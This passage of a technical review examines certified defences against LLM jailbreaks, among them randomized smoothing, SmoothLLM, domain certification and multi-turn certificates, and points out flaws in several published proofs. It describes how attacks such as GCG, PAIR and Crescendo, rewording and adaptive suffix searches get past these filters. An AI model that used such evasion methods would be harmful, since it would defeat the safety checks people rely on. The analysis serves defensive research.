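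Let $p_A$ be the share of all possible selections that vote for the winning label, and $p_B$ the share that vote for the runner-up. Now an attacker replaces $r$ of the tokens. A selection that happens to skip all $r$ positions gives the classifier exactly the same text as before, so its vote can't change. The probability of such a selection is

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Every other selection contains at least one planted token, and nothing is known about how the classifier reacts to it. The proof assumes the worst, which is that all of these votes go from the winner to the runner-up. The winner's share can then drop by up to $1-\rho$, and the runner-up's share can rise by up to $1-\rho$. The winner is safe if

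$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-\rho).$$

With only two labels, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the condition becomes $p_A > \tfrac{3}{2} - \rho$. This is what it requires for a 50-token prompt when each vote sees five tokens:

| Replaced tokens | Overlap $\rho$ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.808 | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.647 | 85.3% |
| 6 | 0.513 | 98.7% |
| 7 | 0.454 | impossible |

If an attacker replaces seven tokens, more than half of the votes are based on text that includes a replaced token, so even a unanimous vote on the original prompt doesn't guarantee the result for the edited one. Certifying more edits requires basing each vote on less of the prompt, and three or four words out of 50 are often too few to show what the user wants.

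There are too many possible selections to test them all (about two million in this small example, and vastly more for longer prompts), so the vote uses a random sample. A Clopper–Pearson bound then gives a lower limit for $p_A$. If all 1,000 votes in a sample are "harmful", the limit is 99.3% at 99.9% confidence, which certifies six edits. If 900 are, the limit is about 87%, which certifies four.

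As with Cohen and colleagues' images, the 99.9% covers only the random sampling for one input, so a team that certifies 1,000 prompts this way should expect up to one wrong certificate on average. The certificate also describes the exact majority over all selections. A running system takes a limited number of votes on each prompt, so it has a further small chance of getting the majority wrong.

### An average radius of 14.6

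*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, by Zehua Cheng and colleagues, applies this scheme to Llama 3 8B. The method hides random tokens of the user's message from the rest of the model but always leaves the system prompt and chat template visible. Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model to judge a request from the remaining tokens. They report that GCG's success rate drops from 84.2% to 1.2%, and they claim a "deterministic certificate of safety". When each vote is based on 70% of the message, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

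The certificate is probabilistic, with 99.9% confidence based on 100,000 sampled votes per prompt. The radius is a more serious fault, because the proof in the same paper rules it out.

With a single replaced token, $\rho = 1 - k/N$. If each vote uses 70% of the tokens, then 70% of the votes use the replaced token and $\rho$ is 0.3. The proof requires a lead of more than $2(1-0.3) = 1.4$, but a lead can't exceed 1, so the method can't certify even one edit at this setting.

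The paper's figure of 14.6 results partly from a slip between the proof and the theorem. The last line of the proof derives the threshold $2(1-\rho)$, but the theorem states it as $1-2\rho$, which is lower by 1. The algorithm for computing radii uses the theorem's version.

To argue that their bound is tight, Cheng and colleagues describe a classifier that shows the printed version to be false. It behaves normally unless it sees a secret trigger token, in which case it always votes for the wrong label. Suppose this classifier votes unanimously for "harmful" on the original request, so the lead is 1. This exceeds the printed threshold at 70% retention, which is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so by the theorem the request is safe against one edit. The attacker then replaces one word with the trigger. The 70% of votes that include the trigger all switch to "harmless", and the request gets through.

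Even the printed threshold doesn't allow a radius of 14.6. For two labels, it amounts to requiring that $\rho$ exceed $1 - p_A$. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the Clopper–Pearson limit puts $1 - p_A$ at about $6.9 \times 10^{-5}$. At 70% retention, $\rho$ is at most $0.3^r$, which is 0.00022 for seven edits and 0.000066 for eight. The radius therefore can't be larger than seven, or larger than five for a message of only 20 tokens. Reaching a radius of 15 would take several hundred million unanimous votes.

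The same calculation works for the other settings in the paper. The columns marked "at most" give values for a unanimous vote and a very long message, which is the best case for the method. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that the paper uses to check how much ability the model keeps.

| Share of tokens each vote sees | Radius by the proof, at most | Radius by the printed theorem, at most | Median radius reported | MMLU score reported |
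|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 1 | 26 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 1 | 18 | 18 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 13 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 4 | 1 | 68.3% |

Every reported median exceeds the proof's limit, and the medians at 50% and 70% also exceed the printed theorem's limit, so the error in the theorem can't fully explain the discrepancy.

The paper has other inconsistencies. The average radius varies by attack, from 14.3 for AutoDAN to 15.2 for TAP, but a certificate around an original request can't depend on which attack someone later tries. If the radii instead describe the attacked prompts, they show only that a few more edits to an already attacked prompt wouldn't change the decision. The paper also says it covers inserted and deleted tokens, but its proof compares two messages position by position, and inserting a word at the front shifts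 every later word. At 70% retention, accuracy on harmless tasks is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, though the paper describes both as MMLU scores.

These calculations use the paper's February 2026 version, and a later version may correct the theorem or the radii. The fall in GCG's success rate was measured, so it doesn't depend on the theorem. A corrected theorem would still give a certificate, but it would cover only one edit when each vote uses 40% of the message and perhaps six when each uses 10%. At 10%, the exam score is 34.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

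In its comparison with earlier defences, the paper leaves the certified accuracy of erase-and-check blank and calls the method heuristic. This is wrong, because the erase-and-check theorem is correct as printed.

### Squeezing robustness from both sides

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) obtain much smaller radii from a sound version of the same argument. They first use strong attacks to set an upper limit on robustness. If an attack breaks a defence on 90% of prompts, the defence can be robust on at most the other 10%. The true robustness lies between this upper limit and the lower limit given by a certificate.

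Chen and colleagues' attack, I²-GCG, assumes an attacker with full access to the model and its defence. It changes one suffix token at a time and keeps the changes that work. On 50 AdvBench prompts and three models, it reduced the robustness of a perplexity filter and three other non-random defences to 0% in eleven of the twelve model-defence combinations and to 2% in the other. They judged responses by checking for a list of refusal phrases. They add that such defences may still be useful in practice, because most attackers know much less about the model and its defence.

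A mistake in setting up an attack can make a defence look much more robust than it is. With 100 steps, I²-GCG beat the perplexity filter on Llama 3 8B in 88% of attempts. The rate fell to 8% when the attack targeted the bare model and ignored the filter. It fell to 9.3% when the attack searched over one division of the text into tokens while the model received another, which an extra space can cause. A tester who made either mistake would have reported more than 90% robustness for a defence that the attack breaks 99.3% of the time when given 500 steps.

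I²-GCG did far worse against defences that alter the prompt at random, with measured robustness staying between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues argue persuasively that these numbers are too high. A 20-token suffix has room for an instruction such as "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous", which could turn a harmful request into one that a detector may reasonably pass. True worst-case robustness against 20 free tokens should therefore be low. The randomness mostly makes it hard to tell whether a change to the suffix helped the attack.

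Guarantees for random defences rest on a proof. Suppose a detector flags the original request in a share $p_A$ of its randomly altered versions. The proof considers the worst detector consistent with this fact, which is the one that flags altered versions of the attacked request least often. Finding it is the knapsack problem from computer science. Each altered version is an item, and its weight is its probability under the original request. The worst detector fills a knapsack of size $p_A$ while keeping the total probability under the attacked request as low as possible. It does this by taking the items with the lowest ratio of attacked probability to original probability first.

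Random masking makes the sum easy. Suppose each token disappears behind a mask with probability $\beta$, and the attacker changes $d$ tokens. If the masks cover all $d$ changed positions, which has probability $\beta^d$, the original and the attacked request look identical. Every other version of the original is one that the attacked request can never produce, so it costs nothing. The worst detector takes all of those, and what it still has to flag gives the bound

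$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d),$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of the attacked request's versions that the detector flags. If a majority is needed, $p_{\text{adv}}$ must stay above one half, which is the same as $p_A - p_B > 2(1-\beta^d)$. This is the threshold from Cheng and colleagues' proof, with $\beta^d$ in place of $\rho$, and Chen and colleagues reach it by a different route.

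The analysis also covers replacing the original tokens with random ones instead of masks. For the same vote, this certifies a radius at least as large as masking does, and sometimes larger. With random replacement, a detector built on GPT-4o reached an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on AdvBench. When the attacker could change only a padded region at the end of the prompt, a detector built on Llama 3 8B averaged 6.41. The two figures come from different models and threat models, so they don't show that one detector is better. GCG's usual suffix has 20 tokens, about three times the larger average.

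Both radii apply to detectors. Chen and colleagues describe two other properties one might certify. The first is that the chatbot won't begin its answer with "sure", the opening that many automatic attacks aim for. Guaranteeing that "sure" isn't the most likely first word requires keeping its probability below one over the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and random masking, certifying even one edit would mean hiding each token more than 99.99% of the time, which would leave the model almost nothing to read. The guarantee also wouldn't cover attacks that aim for a different opening. The second property is that the whole answer is harmless. Certifying this is mathematically possible, but Chen and colleagues expect it to be difficult in practice, and they test only the detector.

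### Finer edits and synonyms

Counting changed tokens is crude because swapping "device" for "gadget" counts the same as swapping it for a string of symbols. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, also measures how far each changed token moves in the model's embedding space, where tokens with similar uses lie close together. It combines random token selection with the kind of Gaussian noise that Cohen and colleagues added to images. To handle suffixes, it pads the original prompt with dummy tokens, so an added suffix replaces padding and the length stays fixed. This avoids the shifting positions that undermine Cheng and colleagues' claim about insertions.

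Whether the finer measure of distance helps against jailbreaks depends on how large a change the certificate covers, because an attacker can replace the original tokens with the most distant ones in the vocabulary. Finer measures seem more promising for innocent variation, such as typos and small changes of wording.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with small changes of wording. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. The method then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms to produce 1,000 versions, groups them by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote among the versions in it. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and 95% confidence, the paper reports average certified radii of 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for the topic of news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. Plain random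 masking achieved 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. None of these tasks involves detecting harmful requests, so the radii don't apply to jailbreaks.

There are also reasons to doubt that they are valid for the tasks themselves. Wang and colleagues derive the condition $p_A - p_B > 2\gamma(1-\rho)$ from a bound that Levine and Feizi proved in 2020 for images with randomly removed pixels. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the same threshold as in the deletion argument. But that argument only works if the classifier sees nothing of a removed word. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", and the method then replaces "polite" with one of its synonyms, the classifier sees a word that still depends on the attacker's change. In the worst case, this could affect every vote, including those the proof counts as safe. Values of $\gamma$ below 1 make the radius even larger, and they rely on an assumption about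 how well the synonyms preserve the original meaning.

Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues compute the radius on the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text. One edit to the full text could change which words the language model rates as important, and so change several words of the shortened text at once.

### Bounding the answer instead of the prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (ICLR 2025), Emde, Paren and colleagues bound the probability that a model gives one particular answer. The bound holds for every possible prompt, so they don't need to consider edits separately.

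The setting is a chatbot with a narrow job, for example answering medical questions. Next to the main model $L$ runs a small guide model $G$, trained only on text about that job. The guide never sees the user's prompt. When $L$ proposes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the system compares the probability that $L$ gave to the answer with the probability that $G$ gives it, and lets the answer through only if

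$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le k N_y,$$

where $N_y$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $k$ is a setting that the developer chooses. After $T$ rejected proposals the system declines to answer.

The proof takes two lines. If $L(y \mid x)$ is greater than $2^{kN_y} G(y)$, the system never releases $y$. If it isn't, then each proposal is $y$ with a probability of at most $2^{kN_y} G(y)$, and there are at most $T$ proposals. Either way,

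$$\Pr(\text{the system answers } y \text{ to } x) \;\le\; 2^{kN_y} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The prompt $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can't do anything to raise the bound.

Suppose $k = 5$, $T = 1$, and a medical guide gives a 20-token answer about tax fraud an average probability of one in a thousand per token. The bound is then $2^{100} \times 10^{-60}$, or about $10^{-30}$. For a three-token answer with the same average, the bound is much weaker, about 1 in 30,000, because there are fewer small factors to multiply.

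In the experiments, Emde and colleagues set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers. In each of three domains, at least 95% of the off-topic answers then had a bound below $10^{-10}$. Stricter limits lowered the medical system's score on a benchmark of medical questions. It scored 73.4% with no restriction, 66.7% when no off-topic answer in the test set could exceed a probability of $10^{-5}$, and 47.7% when the limit was $10^{-10}$.

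These bounds are sound and very small, but each one applies to a single exact answer. Emde and colleagues give the example of a company that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year from its list of forbidden answers. They recommend a limit of about $10^{-9}$. Ten requests a second come to about 315 million a year, so the limit is right if the list has one entry. If it has 10,000 entries, each with that limit, the bounds add up to $10^{-5}$ and permit about 3,150 forbidden answers a year. A list also can't contain every way of phrasing the same advice. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't bound the total over all forbidden answers, so they define their certificate by the worst single answer.

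Being off-topic is also different from being harmful. A dangerous dose is on topic for a medical chatbot, and the guide may assign it about the same probability as the correct one. Because the guide scores a reply without seeing the question, the guide for a tax-advice chatbot can also pass "Once a year" as a reply to someone who asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues concede that their method is probably "incapable of aligning the model, rather than shushing it".

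### Reworded requests

The usual way to get around methods that certify edits to a prompt is to rephrase the request. Someone who wants the explosives instructions could write "Which things under my sink would blow up if I mixed them?", which asks for much the same information but shares almost no words with the original. Erase-and-check will never recover the original sentence from this one, however many tokens it deletes. In the deletion vote, every position has changed, so $\rho$ is zero and no lead is large enough for the guarantee to hold.

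A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because distance in tokens doesn't track what a person is asking for. Changing "explosive device" to "cleaning paste" in the original request takes only a few tokens and makes it harmless. A radius large enough to include the question about the sink would therefore also include many requests that a good filter should let through.

A filter may also flag the question about the sink, and a certificate can then cover small edits to that wording. But someone has to run the filter on the question to find out, and run it again for each new wording or translation, such as a Welsh version. The proofs extend each result to a small neighbourhood of edits, but the persuasion and role-play that people use in practice mostly fall outside it.

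## Guarantees that depend on assumptions measured on known attacks

The certificates for small edits start from a harmful request and cover an attacker's additions or changes to it. SmoothLLM's certificate starts from a working jailbreak prompt and gives the probability that the defence will stop it. Because no theorem gives that probability for every conceivable jailbreak, the certificate needs an assumption about how jailbreaks behave, and the evidence for that assumption comes from attacks researchers have already run.

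### How SmoothLLM votes

The suffixes that GCG finds are brittle. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, report that GCG succeeded on 98% of prompts against the chatbot Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, and that replacing a random 10% of the characters in each suffix cut both rates to below 1%. The defence exploits this as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the incoming prompt and replace a random share of the characters in each copy.
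2. Send every copy to the model and let a judge label each answer as jailbroken or not.
3. If more than half of the answers are jailbroken, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the others.

With more than six copies, GCG's success rate stayed below 1% on both models. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request. It reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 82% to 47%. SmoothLLM's edits also make ordinary questions harder to read. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

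These are measurements, and the certificate is a separate result. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one altered copy of a given attack fails to jailbreak the model. The copies are independent, so the probability that the vote stops the attack is

$$\Pr(\text{stopped}) = \sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j},$$

where $j$ counts the copies that produce a jailbreak. This is the arithmetic of repeated coin tosses, and it holds for any fixed prompt. The difficulty is finding $\alpha$, and here Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails exactly when *k* or more characters of the suffix change. Then $\alpha$ is simply the chance that the random edits hit at least *k* suffix characters. For a prompt of $m$ characters with a suffix of $m_S$ characters and $M$ edits,

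$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{M},$$

apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to match the original character.

The average attack on Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. Suppose *k* is 5. Changing 5% of the prompt means eight edits, which hit at least five suffix characters about half the time ($\alpha$ = 0.51 with the correction), and a vote over ten copies stops the attack with a probability of only 66%. Changing 10% means 16 edits and gives $\alpha$ = 0.992, and the vote would then fail less than once in a billion attempts. Because the vote turns a modest advantage per copy into near certainty, the guarantee depends heavily on whether $\alpha$ is right.

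The paper's printed formula has $\binom{M}{i}$ where it should have $\binom{m_S}{i}$. With 16 edits, the printed weights would sum to about 0.00002 instead of 1. The paper's charts show high success probabilities, so they presumably come from the correct formula.

### What the k-unstable assumption rules out

Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying". Read literally, it is false whenever two suffixes of the same length both work for the same request and differ in *k* or more characters. For example, an attacker might run GCG twice and get two unrelated strings of 96 characters. If they differ as much as strings drawn at random from the 100 characters used in the paper, they differ in about 95 places. If both strings work, neither is k-unstable for any *k* up to about 95, a range that includes the values used in the charts (2, 5 and 8).

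The definition also requires the attack to keep working after fewer than *k* changes. The working suffixes of a given length would then be exactly those within $k-1$ changes of one central string, and only that string could satisfy the definition for a given request. This requirement is easy to drop, because without it the formula still gives a valid lower limit on the probability of stopping the attack.

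SmoothLLM makes a further assumption that appears only in its proof. The method alters the whole prompt, including the harmful request, but the proof counts only changes to the suffix and assumes that changes to the request have no effect. The paper's measurements suggest otherwise. Replacing 10% of the suffix alone left an attack success rate below 1%, whereas replacing 10% of the whole prompt, with two copies, left a rate of 13.9% on Vicuna. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both answers count as jailbroken, so the second rate should have been lower than the first if changes to the request had no effect.

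The likely cause is the judge, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues found that heavily garbled prompts often made the model reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, so many of these "jailbreaks" were probably harmless. They still break the theorem's assumption, because the theorem uses the judge's labels.

### Replacing the cutoff with a curve

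The proof doesn't need every edited suffix to fail. A high enough failure rate under random edits would do, and Adarsh Kumarappan and Ayushi Mehrotra rebuild the certificate on this basis in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, published in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They started from 500 harmful requests, generated GCG and PAIR attacks, and tested them on Llama 2 and Vicuna in their versions with seven billion parameters. They then fitted curves to the gradual fall in success. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly placed replacements, the curve levels off at 1.3%:

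$$\text{success rate after } i \text{ edits} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013.$$

Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the exponential fall by supposing that a few characters in each suffix account for most of its effect, and that every edit has some chance of changing one of them.

They call a suffix *(k, ε)-unstable* if, among the random alterations that change at least *k* of its characters, at most a share ε still produce a jailbreak. Setting ε to zero gives back the part of the original assumption that the proof needs. The new definition refers to the altered prompt as a whole, so it also takes account of edits to the harmful request. The chance that one copy fails to jailbreak the model is then at least

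$$\alpha \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters change}),$$

and the same voting formula gives a lower limit on the probability of stopping the attack.

In their case study, an organisation wants to stop GCG-style attacks on Llama 2 with a probability of at least 95%. Its security team accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at 5.49 edits, so the organisation sets *k* = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and 24 edits, Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically enough.

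By the paper's formula, ten copies are far more than enough. The 24 edits hit at least six suffix characters 97.8% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least $0.95 \times 0.978 = 0.929$. The defence's probability of success is then at least 99.5% with two copies (a tie counts as a success), 98.6% with three, and 99.998% with ten. If the assumption holds, an attack should therefore get through at most about once in 48,000 attempts.

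Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider their certificate more trustworthy because it is based on measured behaviour and lets the user choose an acceptable risk. It also gives different numbers for different attacks. PAIR's success falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off higher, so a defender needs a larger *k* or a larger ε for it. This is an improvement on assuming a cutoff that almost no attack shows. But they are wrong to call the old assumption "overly conservative", because assuming that attacks are more fragile than they are makes a guarantee too optimistic.

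The extension to PAIR is also not explained well enough. The formula splits a prompt into a request and a suffix, while PAIR rewrites the request itself. A defender could treat the whole rewritten prompt as the suffix, but the case study's figures would then no longer apply.

### An average over suffixes

The case study takes ε from the fitted curve and applies it to each suffix. This step is invalid because the curve is an average over many suffixes, while (k, ε)-instability is defined for a single suffix.

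Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any number of edits and the other 95% always fail after six or more. The average success rate after six edits is then 5%, as in the case study. But when an attack uses one of the surviving suffixes, all ten copies produce a jailbreak and SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer. Voting helps when the attack has a separate chance of failing on each copy, so using a hundred copies instead of ten would not change the result for these suffixes.

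The table compares three populations of suffixes with the same average. It assumes that every copy receives at least six edits to its suffix.

| Population of suffixes | Average success, one edited copy | Average success against ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each suffix survives 5% of edits | 5% | 0.0003% |
| One in 20 survives every edit, the rest none | 5% | 5% |
| One in 15 survives three quarters of edits, the rest none | 5% | 6.1% |

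In the last row, voting is a slightly worse defence than sending a single altered copy, because a suffix that survives three quarters of edits wins a vote among ten altered copies about 92% of the time.

If every suffix survives 5% of edits, an attacker who tries suffixes at random would need about 360,000 attempts on average to get through. If instead one suffix in 20 survives every edit, the attacker would need about 20 attempts on average, and could then reuse the successful suffix and get through every time, or publish it.

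The curve is consistent with each of these populations. Its floor of 1.3% might come from a few suffixes that nearly always survive, a small chance of survival shared by all suffixes, or harmless answers that the judge mislabelled. PAIR's higher floor could include a larger group of prompts that nearly always survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute PAIR's resilience to its meaning, which a few spelling errors leave intact, and some persuasive prompts probably keep their meaning better than others.

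The average may also include suffixes that never worked, and editing can only disable a suffix that worked beforehand. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 30.5% at zero edits and 4.4% after six. If the first figure is accurate, the second amounts to about 14% of the working suffixes. But the first figure may be inaccurate. Another curve, fitted for the same model and attack but with blocks of neighbouring characters replaced, gives 20.8% at zero edits, where both curves should give the success rate of the unedited attack.

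Sampling error matters too, because 4.4% is close to the 5% limit. Kumarappan and Mehrotra compute confidence intervals for their measured success rates, but the case study uses the fitted curve without a margin. A rate of 4.4% measured on 500 random suffixes would, by itself, have a 95% upper bound of about 6.2%.

Better measurements could repair the inference for known attacks. A tester could alter each suffix many times and record how often it survives, meaning that it still jailbreaks the model. If 59 alterations of one suffix produce no jailbreak, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the suffix survives at most 5% of alterations. Repeating this for a random sample of suffixes would show how common surviving suffixes are.

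A simpler option is to run SmoothLLM on a random sample of attacks and count how many get through. The Clopper–Pearson bound then applies without any assumption about instability, and in the example with one survivor in 20, the measured rate would correctly come out at about 5%. The certificate would still be useful if it could predict the effect of untested settings, such as a larger number of copies, but those predictions are wrong when suffixes differ in how well they survive.

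Neither repair extends the result to new attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured two kinds of attack on two models from 2023. They warn that the fitted values may not carry over to other combinations of attack and model, and that a user would have to fit the curve again for each one. They also assume that the attacker can't see the random edits or adjust the suffix to them while SmoothLLM is processing a prompt. But an attacker can still send different suffixes on different occasions and keep those that work despite the edits, which are the ones hidden by the average. An attacker with a copy of the model could also search for such suffixes by testing each candidate under many random edits.

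Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG, aimed at a smoother stand-in for their defence, and found it no stronger than the ordinary attack. One failed attempt is weak evidence about the worst case. Chen and colleagues argue that understanding the worst case requires either stronger adaptive attacks with full access to the defence or a theoretical certificate.

### Certifying a conversation

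All of this concerns a single prompt, but many attacks take several messages. In August 2026, Yang Liu and colleagues proposed a certificate for whole conversations in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They represent the conversation so far as a point in an embedding space, part of which counts as safe. At each turn, the attacker sees the current point and chooses a message within a few character edits of some reference message. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the conversation stays safe throughout, whichever allowed messages the attacker chooses.

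The simplest such limit is the product mentioned earlier, which is $p^n$ for $n$ turns. Here $p$ is the worst-case probability of remaining safe for one more turn, taken over every safe point and every allowed message. With $p$ = 0.95, the limit is 36% after 20 turns, and a developer who needs 90% could certify only two turns. Liu and colleagues prove that, without further structure, no better limit is possible for some systems. Their example is a system with no memory, in which each turn is safe with probability $p$ whatever happened before.

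To get a better limit, Liu and colleagues introduce *safety persistence*. A system has this property if, from any safe point and against any allowed attacker, the next point has a probability of at least $\beta$ of being safe and keeping a set fraction of the current point's distance from the unsafe region. The limit after $n$ turns is then $\beta^n$, which they present as an improvement when $\beta > p$.

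By their own definitions, $\beta$ can't be larger than $p$. Remaining safe and keeping a distance is a stricter requirement than remaining safe, so

$$\Pr(\text{safe and distance kept}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{safe})$$

for every point and every message. The worst case on the left is therefore no higher than the worst case on the right. If an estimate of $\beta$ exceeds an estimate of $p$, either $p$ was a loose lower limit or one of the estimates is off. For Llama 2, the reported values are 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $p$.

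Liu and colleagues also sort conversations into four clusters. They estimate separately how safe it is to stay in a cluster and to move between clusters, then multiply the results along the worst route. Their combined formula also includes persistence, but for a route with $\tau$ moves between clusters, it simplifies to the cluster formula multiplied by $\beta^\tau$, which can't increase the result. Yet the paper reports a higher limit for the combined formula than for the cluster formula, 0.36 against 0.34 for Llama 2 at five turns.

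The estimates have the same problem as the curve for SmoothLLM, because they use samples to support a claim about every case. The definition of persistence covers every safe point and every attacker. To estimate $\beta$, Liu and colleagues sample 100 pairs of a conversation and a message from each cluster, let the model reply, and count how often the reply meets the condition. They then take the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval can bound the success rate for messages drawn the same way, but not for the worst message, which an attacker would choose.

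One of the example requests, for a tutorial on picking a lock, has 48 characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ ways to replace exactly five of them, before counting insertions and deletions. If a thousand of those versions made the model comply, 100 random draws would almost certainly miss them all. The measured $\beta$ could then be close to 1 even if the true value, which has to hold against the attacker's best choice, was close to 0.

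### What it means that no test broke the bound

Liu and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 with two attacks. One, called "static," makes random edits at every turn. The other imitates Crescendo, a published attack that begins with innocent questions and works up to the harmful one. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Turns | $p^n$ | Certified limit | Measured safety, static | Measured safety, Crescendo-style |
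|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 73% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 85% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 30% | 22% |
| Vicuna 7B | 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 40% | 30% |

Measured safety was above the certified lower limit in every case, and the paper says this confirms that the bounds are "not violated in practice". But the limit is a claim about the worst allowed attacker. Testing with attacks can only give an upper limit on worst-case robustness, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, and weak attacks give a loose one. If the best allowed attack on Llama 2 left only 10% of five-turn conversations safe, the certified limit of 36% would be false, but the tests would still have found 66% and 55%.

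A test could have refuted the limit by finding safety clearly below it, so the results are some evidence for the limit, but how much depends on how strong the attacks were. The static attack picks its edits at random instead of searching for harmful ones. The original Crescendo uses a language model to adapt each message to the last reply, whereas Liu and colleagues wrote ten fixed sequences of messages by hand for each category of harm. They describe their version as a weaker but reproducible adversary. A proper test would use an attack that searches, at each turn, for the allowed message most likely to make the model comply.

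The measurements are also less precise than the paper states. It gives 95% margins of at most five percentage points, but a result of 55 safe conversations out of 100 has a margin of about ten. This does not change the comparison, because the gaps between the limits and the measurements are 18 to 30 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest that their clusters and persistence may capture a kind of safety that extends beyond character edits, since the Crescendo-style attack never pushed safety below the limit. But their introduction cites near-perfect success for the original Crescendo in fewer than ten turns, and success rates of 96–98% for X-Teaming, an attack in which several language models cooperate. At those rates, at most about 4% of conversations would stay safe, well below the certified limits for five and ten turns. The models and judges may differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but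 it suggests that the limits held because the test attack was mild.

Those stronger attacks wouldn't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't cover them. Liu and colleagues state that the formal certificate applies only when each message stays within a small edit distance of its reference (five characters in the main experiments). They also caution that the clusters come from 500 safe conversations and may not include the places where an attacker would lead the model. A user who asks about home security, then how locks work, then what tools locksmiths carry is writing new messages rather than making small edits to the references, so the certificate gives no probability for that conversation.

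## Guarantees about the average over a population of prompts

A guarantee about an average can cover conversations like the one about locks, which certificates for small edits leave out. It requires only a population of prompts and a way to sample from it at random. The population can include long conversations, translations and role-play as well as typing errors.

Drawing prompts at random lets a sample support claims about prompts that nobody tested. The expected number of failures in the sample then depends on what share of the population's prompts fail, but not on which ones. A sample can therefore bound the share of prompts that fail, but it can't show that any particular untested prompt won't fail.

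### Prompts drawn by a program

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, certify models for *counterfactual bias*, a prejudiced difference between answers to prompts that differ only in a demographic word. In one test, the model continues the sentence "Desktop automation refers to software programming" once for a man and once for a woman, and a detector compares the two answers. A short program draws a random prefix and puts it in front of both prompts. The certificate bounds the probability of an unbiased result,

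$$\Pr_{P\sim\Delta}\big[D(L(P_1),\dots,L(P_s)) = 0\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the population of prompt sets that the program produces, $L$ is the model, and the detector $D$ returns 0 when it finds no bias.

The paper uses three such programs. One strings random tokens together. Another takes a well-known jailbreak, mixes in instructions from a second jailbreak and replaces a few tokens at random. The last adds random noise to the jailbreak's numerical representation, which requires access to the model's internals.

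For each of 250 sentences about professions, Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 prefixes from each population and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table shows the average interval for some of their models, which date from 2023 and 2024, and the share of unbiased answers with the unmodified jailbreak.

| Model | Unaltered jailbreak | Random tokens | Altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
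| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 92–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

Testing a population of prompts can reveal more than a fixed test. GPT-4 almost never gave biased answers with the published jailbreak, but it did so noticeably more often when the jailbreak's text was randomly altered. Some of the good scores are less impressive than they look because refusals count as unbiased, and Claude, Llama and GPT-4 sometimes refused to answer.

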